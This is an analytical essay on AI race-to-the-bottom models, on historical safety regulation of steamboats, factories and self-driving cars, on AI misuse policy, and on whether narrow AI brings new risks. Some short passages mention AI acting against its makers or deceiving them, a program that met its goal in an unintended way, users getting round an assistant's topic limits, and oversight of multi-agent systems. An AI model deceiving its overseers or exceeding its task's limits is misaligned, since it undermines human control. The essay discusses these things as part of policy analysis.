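Each team has a *capability* between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI. The AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30%.

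A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which will rarely change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10. But if they range from 0 to 0.1, almost any team can win by dropping enough precautions.

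Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

The calculation is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.2. Winning that way is worth about s − 0.2 to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing, so the runner-up will overtake whenever s is above 0.2. To keep its lead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.4. In general,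 the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, weak teams take more risks and strong ones can be more careful. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. If no team knows even its own capability, all choose the same level, μ/(en). A slightly lower level would improve a team's chance of winning, but it would also make any win more dangerous, and at μ/(en) these effects cancel out.

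When capabilities run from 0 to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows the enmity or the range of capabilities in a real race, so these results aren't forecasts, but they do show what makes the danger rise or fall. It rises with enmity and, in this case, also with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries, work on joint projects or merge. They also suggest steering research towards methods where skimping on safety gives a team little advantage.

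Adding teams doesn't always make disaster more likely. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the race is always safest when teams have no idea where they stand. The paper treats this as its most surprising result, since one might expect teams to behave more sensibly when they know their position. It calls this an *information hazard*, meaning that true information does harm. The paper described AI researchers at the time as close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true of companies that now compare their models on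 public tests at every release.

Even in this model, when teams already know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' doesn't always add to the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's. Secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement, an effect the formulas leave out.

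### When luck helps to decide the winner

A team that is ahead by a hair always wins in this model, which isn't how research works. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They consider two states, and if k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

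Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than the other's wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one that Armstrong and his co-authors described.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety improves a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, as the firms in Vickers's patent races did, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically. The second effect is stronger in a decisive race, so openness adds to the danger. When luck matters more, openness makes the race safer than if each state knows only its own capability. In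 the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness switches from safer to more dangerous when m is about 6.

This correction matters to anyone who wants AI companies to tell each other or a regulator how far they have got. The 2013 model seems to count against such disclosure when enmity is high, but the later model supports it unless a small lead nearly decides the race. The later model does confirm one earlier finding, that states that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

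Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War examples to illustrate how information affects races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check, believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, was public. It showed that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret without setting off a race.

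The examples fit the model, but they don't test it very well. One case was picked for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, and the missile and satellite cases are clearer evidence that countries sped up than that they gave up safety. The example of decisiveness is also a weak test. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer, and the United States put enormous sums into the project. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Greater decisiveness may explain the change, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime.

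A large lead doesn't always make a race safe either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a state that is behind holds back from a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state isn't very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile.

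Emery-Xu and his co-authors also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, the losers run dangerous tests too. If the overall danger depends on both sides, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and relies on the other to be careful. In the version of the model where no state knows its capability, this can cut safety by half when enmity is at its highest and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's.

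### Is there anything about AI in the model?

Early readers of *Racing to the Precipice* noticed that nothing in its mathematics is specific to AI. Replacing "AI" with an easy way to engineer living things, or with a terrible new weapon, would leave every equation unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues had already said on their first page that the model could apply to other races, especially those with a large advantage for whoever finishes first. Emery-Xu and his co-authors wrote their version for any powerful and dangerous military technology. One of their examples is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

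Defenders of the paper replied that few other technologies have such payoffs. In the model, a safe win brings enormous benefits and a failure ruins everyone, including those who lost the race. Nuclear weapons fit this badly. If neither superpower had built them, both would have been roughly where they started, with more money. Coming second wasn't a disaster either, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States and remained a superpower for decades. (It might have been a disaster to come second to Nazi Germany, which in the model's terms is a case of very high enmity.)

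Bioengineering fits the model better than the defenders allowed. The winner could become rich and healthy, the losers could share some of the benefit, and a mistake could start a plague that kills people everywhere. So the payoffs aren't unique to AI, though they may be unusually large there. This somewhat supports the continuity view, because the reason to skimp on safety is the same as in other races. But the model can't show whether AI's stakes are unlike those of earlier technologies, because the stakes are one of its assumptions.

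The economic model also assumes a single race with one winner. AI companies have so far released one system after another, and a company that falls behind can still sell its product and catch up with the next release. That makes losing less serious and leaves room for the cooperation that repeated games allow. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a small lead might become permanent, and the race would be much closer to the one in the economic model. Naudé warned that companies may act as if they are in such a race even if that never happens.

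## The case that AI's risks are ordinary

The main historical argument for the continuity view is that races to the bottom have ended before. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Companies in these industries could skimp on safety because workers, passengers and customers bore most of the damage. Careless firms lost little because customers can rarely judge the safety of a product, or workers the safety of a factory. Once regulation makes companies pay for this damage, Narayanan and Kapoor write, "the race goes away".

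They mention inspections, audits, liability and labels as possible kinds of regulation, without insisting on any one. In many cases they expect the market to be the main safeguard, because few businesses will keep paying for an AI system that makes costly mistakes.

Their claim doesn't cover military AI, because much of it is secret and rivalry between armed forces works differently. They also treat competition between countries separately. They worry more about races to put AI to use than about races to invent better AI, because they think most of the harm arises from use. They admit that a company could be so large that its failure would do enormous damage before it went out of business, for example if an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device caused a catastrophic loss of data. In their view, the problem in that case is one company having so much power, and the remedy is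 to spread that power out.

Narayanan and Kapoor want separate rules for each sector. Aviation regulators already have safety standards and can penalise airlines and manufacturers that break them. They have held AI to those standards instead of relaxing them. A company that makes a general model, by contrast, can't foresee everything its customers will do with it. Even a single sector may be too broad for one rule. An insurer might use AI to decide who gets paid, or only to turn scanned forms into text, and a rule written for the first use would make little sense for the second.

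### Other reasons for the same view

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI causes less unpaid harm to begin with. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argued that when an AI system acts against its makers' wishes, the harm falls mostly on the makers and their customers, so they have good reason to test it, including in unusual situations and for signs of deception. He compared the worst failures to military coups and to managers who steal from a firm's owners, which harm the organisation but don't usually threaten the rest of the world. If outsiders might suffer more than the makers, he would extend liability and perhaps require insurance.

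Hanson also responds to the fear that AI systems won't share human morals. He thinks people mostly obey the law because they fear punishment and disapproval, not because they are kind. Anyone who joins a violent grab for other people's property also has to worry about being the target of the next one. AI systems could have the same reasons to behave. But this works only as long as someone can catch and punish them, and people who fear a loss of control doubt that anyone will be able to.

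Others object to regulating a technique rather than its uses. The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, points out that the law bans stabbings, not knives. American regulators already divide software by its use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees the programs that run reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration those in aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration those in medical devices. Arkoudas thinks a single agency for all AI would make as little sense as a single agency for all software. When criminals began to launder money with cryptocurrency, the problem was still money laundering, and most launderers kept using older methods.

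The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a difficult case for all of these arguments. Hugging Face was an outside company, not OpenAI or one of its customers. The break-in also happened during a test, before anyone had put the agents to a use that a sector's regulator would oversee. The wider liability Hanson proposes could still apply here, but rules about hospitals or aircraft would not have prevented the break-in.

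Arkoudas also argues that ordinary software errors have done far more damage than AI, and that people have a long record of overreacting to new technology. In 1819 a German newspaper warned that street lighting would make robbers bold, and some people thought the human body couldn't survive a train journey at more than 30 miles an hour. Fears that now look silly are easy to collect, but some fears of new technology were justified, including the fear of steamboat boilers.

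### Steamboats

Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, had already looked to steam engines for lessons about computers. In a passage quoted in Memex's *Steam coming out of your subroutines?*, she argues that people have faced useful but dangerous inventions before and can avoid repeating old mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor include steamboats among their examples, and the steamboat figures are good enough to test their claim.

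In 1824 the boiler of the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill in Congress failed to pass. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60, and the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, but few people on the rivers read their report. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151. Congress passed a safety law that July.

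The 1838 law relied heavily on legal liability. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit, and prosecutors could charge a careless captain or engineer with manslaughter. The law also required regular inspections, but it gave inspectors little guidance on what to look for, and the boat's owner paid them five dollars per inspection. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) describes the result as a race to the bottom among inspectors, who competed for fees. A captain whose route crossed several districts could choose the most lenient inspector.

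The penalties didn't work either. Prosecutors brought only eighteen cases in ten years and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Few victims sued. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) attributes this partly to steamboat owners typically being *judgment-proof*, meaning that they had too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. The commissioner of patents reported complaints that the severe liability rule had driven out good owners and left the business to worse ones.

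Congress tried again in 1852 with a law that gave inspectors a salary and told them to test every passenger boat's boilers each year with water at one and a half times the permitted pressure. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so the crew couldn't tamper with it. Engineers and pilots needed licences, which inspectors could take away, and a board of senior inspectors could write new rules as problems came up. At the owners' request, Congress dropped the rule that made an explosion evidence of negligence.

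Langlois and his co-authors estimated traffic and death rates on the western rivers, meaning the Mississippi and the rivers connected to it. Multiplying the two gives these totals:

| Years | Federal safety law | Deaths from boiler explosions | Deaths per billion miles travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | None for most of the period | about 940 | about 265 |
| 1839–52 | The 1838 law | about 1,560 | about 92 |
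| 1853–60 | The 1852 law | about 580 | about 28 |

The distances are the total miles travelled by all passengers and crew. Total deaths rose after 1838 because people travelled almost five times as far, but each mile was much safer. The 1838 law doesn't seem to have caused the improvement, since Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from it. Safety had been improving since the 1820s, as builders and crews learned from experience. For instance, the pumps that fed water to the boilers used to stop whenever the boat did, which is one reason so many boilers exploded at the dock. By 1852 many boats had a separate pump that kept running.

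The 1852 law did make a difference. If the earlier trend had continued, the western rivers would have had about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but they had 47. The gap was smaller by the end, with 6 explosions in 1860 against an expected 10, so the law may mostly have brought forward improvements that would have come anyway. Something else may have changed in the early 1850s. The inspectors reported after their first year that deaths had fallen by 75%, and left readers to judge whether the law or luck was responsible.

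It took 28 years to get from the first bill to a law that worked, and boiler explosions killed about 2,500 people on the western rivers between 1825 and 1852. Steamboats remained dangerous in other ways, and *Scientific American* counted 487 deaths on steamers in 1860, 308 of them from collisions. The law didn't end boiler disasters either. The explosion of the *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than 1,500 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

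This history supports the continuity view on the main point, because ordinary regulation did make a deadly industry safer. But it doesn't fit the explanation that companies behave once they have to pay. Congress first tried making owners pay, which failed because they had little money and victims rarely sued. Inspections and licences worked better, as Shavell's criteria would suggest for firms that can't pay for the harm they do. Many owners wanted the government to license engineers. Langlois and his co-authors suggest that licensing may have freed them from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each was tempted to save money by hiring someone unqualified.

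The 1852 steamboat law also shows the danger of regulating one sector at a time, because it didn't cover the boilers in factories. As late as 1897, about one boiler a day exploded in the United States. A boiler explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905 and led to a state boiler law in 1908, according to the engineering magazine Design World. Engineers published a general boiler code in 1914, despite companies' complaints that government was meddling in private business. In *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Bartrip (1980) blames much of the trouble in Britain on courts and common law that failed to adjust to the new technology. A regulator can solve a problem in its own sector while the same machine keeps killing people in others, and AI is going into far more kinds of workplace than boilers did.

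### Factories, aircraft and cars

Other industries on Narayanan and Kapoor's list followed a similar course, at different speeds. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle shirt factory in New York killed 146 garment workers, many of them trapped behind a locked door. The state passed dozens of factory laws over the next few years. A 1906 law sent federal inspectors into slaughterhouses to protect people who ate the meat, but Congress didn't pass a general workplace safety law until 1970. Congress regulated aviation sooner, requiring licences for pilots and aircraft in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Much of the industry supported the law because it wanted passengers to trust flying.

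Regulation often came soon after a disaster. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought that single disasters close to home moved legislators more than any calculation of total losses. Regulation that depends on disasters is partly a matter of luck, and it works badly for dangers that kill people one at a time.

Cars in the United States, for example, killed about 182 people per billion vehicle miles in the mid-1920s and about 26 in 1987. This improvement took sixty years, and in the early decades people didn't consider safety the manufacturers' responsibility. Newer regulators aren't necessarily quicker. Pierce (2017) contrasts the steamboat board, which issued scores of rules in a few years, with the modern US car-safety agency, which took almost twenty years to issue the only rule he considers effective.

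### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's best modern example is the self-driving car industry, where they compared four companies in April 2025. Waymo had expanded cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise had been more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to shut down. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had sold its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics often accused of testing on its own customers, was facing lawsuits and investigations. Waymo was also the most successful of the four, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its safety contributed to its success.

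They give regulators a small share of the credit. Several federal and local agencies set standards and collected evidence without imposing heavy rules, and companies knew they could lose their licences.

Waymo's safety figures have remained good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may be a poor guide to the safety of the cars now on the road.

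Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. It paused freeway rides in the spring of 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents and a recall of about 4,000 cars, the company's sixth. In the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that a car might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might enter one because it gave too much priority to avoiding something else. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. In August the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved its plan to carry passengers in more of the state.

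The fix didn't work. On November 5 three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and in a separate incident one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 another state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order covered only California, but Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides everywhere. It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

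This is close to how the continuity view says regulation should work. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the recent incidents, yet it lost its freeway business within a week. By contrast, steamboat passengers waited fourteen years for Congress to replace a law that didn't work. The Waymo case also shows why regulators can't simply trust the company with the best record.

But self-driving cars are an unusually easy case. Waymo needed a permit before it could carry anyone, and anybody can see a car in the wrong place. Waymo also owns every car it had to recall, whereas nobody can recall an *open-weight* AI model, one that its developer has published for anyone to download and run. Four companies are also too few to show that safety leads to success, especially since a regulator's decision contributed so much to Cruise's fall. A careless company might have done very well in an industry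 without permits.

### Social media

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give an example where the pattern failed. The programs that choose what people see on social media are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. The companies have competed hard, and TikTok's success pushed its rivals to fill their feeds with more recommended posts. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies have probably neglected safety, that the market didn't correct this, and that regulators were slow to act.

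They suggest two reasons why transport has gone better. First, after a car crash, investigators can often work out whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. If a teenager becomes depressed after years on several apps, nobody can say with much confidence what part any one app played, and researchers still disagree about the effects on teenagers in general. Second, societies have had more than a century to decide what they expect of vehicles.

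Social media fails one of the conditions for externalities, that someone can trace the harm. The size of the harm is also hard to estimate, so a tax or a safety standard can't easily replace lawsuits. Social media also has no equivalent of the *Moselle*, a single event that everyone agrees was a disaster and that forces legislators to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to collect evidence early and companies to be open about what their systems do. These measures are sensible, but the need for them weakens the comparison with industries that regulation made safer. Those industries mostly did harm that people could see, such as burned factories and exploded boats. A chatbot that slowly deepens a user's delusions, or gives millions of people slightly worse medical advice, could do harm for years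 before anyone proved it. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulators might also act too late if people adopted AI very quickly for important tasks, though they expect adoption to be slow.

### Restricting AI or preparing for misuse

Making AI companies careful doesn't stop criminals from using their products. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about misuse, which doesn't rely on slow adoption because an attacker can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. They argue that the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the tool, and on what governments do to help the defenders.

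They developed this argument in May 2026, in their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. There they set out three criteria for judging how extraordinary a restriction is. They regard voluntary testing before a model's release as fairly mild and export controls on AI chips as modest, but consider licences for AI models and bans on open-weight models much more extreme. They ask anyone who wants such measures to say where they would stop, since otherwise governments may demand more power each time AI improves.

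Kapoor and Narayanan object to nonproliferation mainly because they think it wouldn't last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to hide. Even so, controlling these weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. The basic methods are public, and they estimate that widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls could fail suddenly, and a country that had relied on them would be badly prepared.

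Restrictions could also create new weaknesses. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, much of the economy will depend on those models, and one flaw could affect all of it. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compared this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

They also think governments tend to overreach when a technology frightens them. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. But they acknowledge that societies have sometimes accepted wider government powers, as when terrorists' use of dynamite led to more surveillance.

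The usefulness of restrictions depends largely on how long they would keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. Permanent controls are hardly worth the burden if rivals need only a few months to catch up, but restrictions would be much more useful if catching up took several years. Even a few months might allow hospitals and power companies to fix their worst weaknesses, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. A government could therefore use some restrictions to gain time to build resilience.

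To build resilience, they propose helping schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses find and fix security flaws in their software, and paying people who report such flaws. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan take encouragement from *fuzzers*, programs that feed software unusual inputs to see what breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download these programs, but defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The early internet is a less encouraging example, because for a while fifteen-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI may again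 give attackers a temporary advantage.

Some policies in this strategy, such as encouraging open-weight models and having several competing regulators, would help if AI is an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Someone who holds the discontinuity view might reply that a government can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

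Their case for resilience is also in tension with their argument about races. They say that companies stopped racing when those companies had to bear the cost of poor safety, yet they count it as an advantage of resilience that it "does not impose costs on AI companies". If the hospital or the taxpayer pays for the hospital's defences, the AI company has no added reason to make its model harder to misuse. One can defend this on Coase's grounds, since patching the hospital's software may be cheaper than restricting a model that millions of people use for good purposes. But the people exposed to the risk then still bear its cost, unless the government taxes AI companies to pay for the defences.

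Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have done so little to build resilience because it needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily, and many people will feel that the companies deserve it. They think governments that put off building resilience will have to impose restrictions anyway, with greater drawbacks and worse results.

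## The case that narrow AI would bring no wholly new challenge

A Waymo car may misjudge a construction zone, but nobody expects it to start trading shares or writing malware. Many people who think general AI is dangerous in a new way would still call a system like this one ordinary. Their argument has four steps:

1. A narrow system has no goals outside its task.
2. When it does harm, the cause is therefore a fault, someone's misuse, competitive pressure on the people who built it, or a side effect of the task itself.
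3. Societies have dealt with all of these before and have remedies for them.
4. So narrow AI may do familiar kinds of harm faster or on a larger scale, but it creates no wholly new kind of problem.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) supports the claim about goals by comparing narrow AI to conventional software. Everyone can predict that a top chess program will play chess, though nobody can predict its every move, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. The makers of a general model may not foresee even the range of things it can do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it developed many abilities that nobody had planned.

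A narrow system can still carry out its task in a way nobody wanted. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2015) mentions an experiment in which a program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. This small-scale misalignment did no damage because the program controlled only a circuit board. The argument that narrow AI would bring no wholly new challenge depends on such limits.

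### A market crash and a hospital alarm

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about 20 minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes* reports that more than 300 securities traded at prices 60% or more below their levels moments earlier.

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators traced the crash to a trader who was selling 75,000 futures contracts to protect an investment in shares. The trader used a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If alarm pushed the volume up to 50,000, it would sell 4,500. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first. FOW's *Big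 E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they then "aggressively" sold about 2,000 of them in three minutes.

The selling program was too simple to count as AI by most definitions, but the crash is a good test of what happens when narrow programs act faster than people can follow. Exchanges already had a remedy in *circuit breakers*, rules used since 1988 that halt trading when prices fall too far. In 2010 a halt required a fall of 10%, but the market fell only 9%. Five weeks later the SEC, the American markets regulator, approved a pause for any share in the S&P 500 index whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2012 it lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to 7%.

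These rules needed repairs. Another flash crash followed on August 24, 2015, and the fund executive Eric Pollackov partly blames a breakdown of the safeguards for the trouble it caused exchange-traded funds. The market-wide halts were used on four days in March 2020. In the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the SEC concluded that the halts had worked as designed and did not appear to have harmed the market, but that evidence on whether they had calmed it was inconclusive. Still, the idea is old. The exchange stops the machines for 15 minutes so that people can catch up, and it can do this because all the traders depend on it.

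The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool with a plain fault. It was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That is an excellent clue in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, but a doctor who already suspects sepsis doesn't need the warning.

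Some medical products look better in their makers' tests than in use, so medicine has long had independent people try them on other patients first. The model's complexity made the error harder to notice, so AI may need more of this testing than older tools did. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The case is less reassuring than their explanation suggests, because hospitals were already relying on the tool when outsiders found the problem.

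### Weapons and biology

A weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself can run on very narrow AI, and it too has precedents. A land mine kills without anyone choosing the victim, and armies have always been under pressure to build faster weapons than their enemies. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen describes the US Air Force's struggle to find enough people to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the overseers were coming to approve decisions without checking them. By 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons whose decisions people could only audit afterwards.

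Most countries banned anti-personnel mines in a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Autonomous weapons may therefore pose a familiar problem that nobody has solved, and it is too generous to say that "societies have remedies" for it.

Specialised biological models are a harder case. Scientists use them to study proteins and design medicines, but they might also help someone create a dangerous disease. Such a model could contribute to a catastrophe even if it were narrow and did nothing until a person asked it a question. Aguirre generally wants lighter rules for narrow systems but would regulate an expert virology system more strictly.

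The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, already treated biology separately. Developers had to report a model trained mainly on biological sequences if its training used more than a thousandth of the computation that triggered reporting for other models. The lower threshold made sense because narrow models can be small, and a regulator who watched only the largest models would miss them. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

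Someone who thinks narrow AI brings no wholly new challenge can answer that using it to make a pathogen is misuse. A person still has to intend the harm and obtain the materials, and governments already restrict dangerous pathogens. That is a fair answer to the charge that the problem is wholly new, but it doesn't make the problem small. Nuclear weapons can do great harm without general intelligence. Severe harm from narrow AI could justify strict controls, including limits on who may obtain a model, even if all of them have precedents.

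### Where narrow AI ends

The argument also depends on a usable line between narrow and general AI. Bill Anderson-Samways, writing for the Social Market Foundation, warned that this line "may prove too fine for comfort". He thought strong narrow AI might even be the shortest route to general AI.

The basic training task of language models, predicting the next word, seems narrow. But as Aguirre points out, predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the result was a surprisingly general system. Driving also looks like a single task, but doing it reliably requires a lot of knowledge about the world.

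Narayanan and Kapoor describe generality as a ladder, where each higher rung means people need less effort to get a computer to do something new. Programmers once had to work out the logic of every task. With machine learning they could collect examples instead, and with a language model they can build a translation program with very little work. No rung marks the point at which narrow AI becomes general.

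One reply is to define a narrow system by what it does instead of what it knows. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) gives the example of a translation system. It might know a great deal about psychology and geophysics, and translate better because of it, but still only translate. This definition is sensible as long as the system stays within its limits. Many products that look narrow, such as a shop's customer-service assistant, are now general models with instructions to stick to one subject, and they aren't really narrow if users can get around those instructions.

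### Many narrow systems working together

Drexler also thought that AI could become generally capable without anyone building a general agent. In his model, *Comprehensive AI Services*, people rely on a large collection of systems that each do a limited job with limited resources. Some of these systems develop new ones. If a hospital wants a new tool, for example, development services help define the task, then design, train and test a system for it, and improve the system once it is in use. AI can speed up its own progress this way without any single system rewriting itself.

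An engineer can test each part of such a collection separately, restrict the information it receives, and have independently built systems check its work. If Drexler is right, people could get nearly everything they want from AI by combining bounded services, so the argument for narrow AI could cover far more than chess programs and cars.

He didn't think this would make AI safe. Criminals could use the services, and someone could use them to build a dangerous agent. He also warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe and unsafe arrangements.

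Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind examine this last possibility in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They imagine a group of agents that produces a financial report. One agent plans the work and combines the results, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another writes code to analyse them. None could have produced the report alone. With enough agents and enough different skills, such a group might be able to do almost anything a person can, even though each member is limited.

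People might not notice when that happened. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a mathematical model of agent groups to argue that an operator could cause the change just by improving how the agents communicate and divide their work. Tests of the individual agents would then give the same results as before. Tomašev and colleagues add that it would be hard to tell who was responsible for such a group's actions, which would weaken any remedy that depends on tracing harm to its source.

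Companies and markets are a precedent even for this. They are groups of people with limited abilities, and they do things that no member could do or perhaps wanted. In the Flash Crash, too, the damage came from programs reacting to each other, and regulators responded with rules for the whole market. Tomašev and his co-authors similarly propose a controlled marketplace for AI agents, cut off from the open internet and from real financial systems, where people check the agents' work before it has any effect outside. But the comparison with companies is limited, because agents can exchange information far faster than employees can, and employees may refuse to go along with a plan they find alarming.

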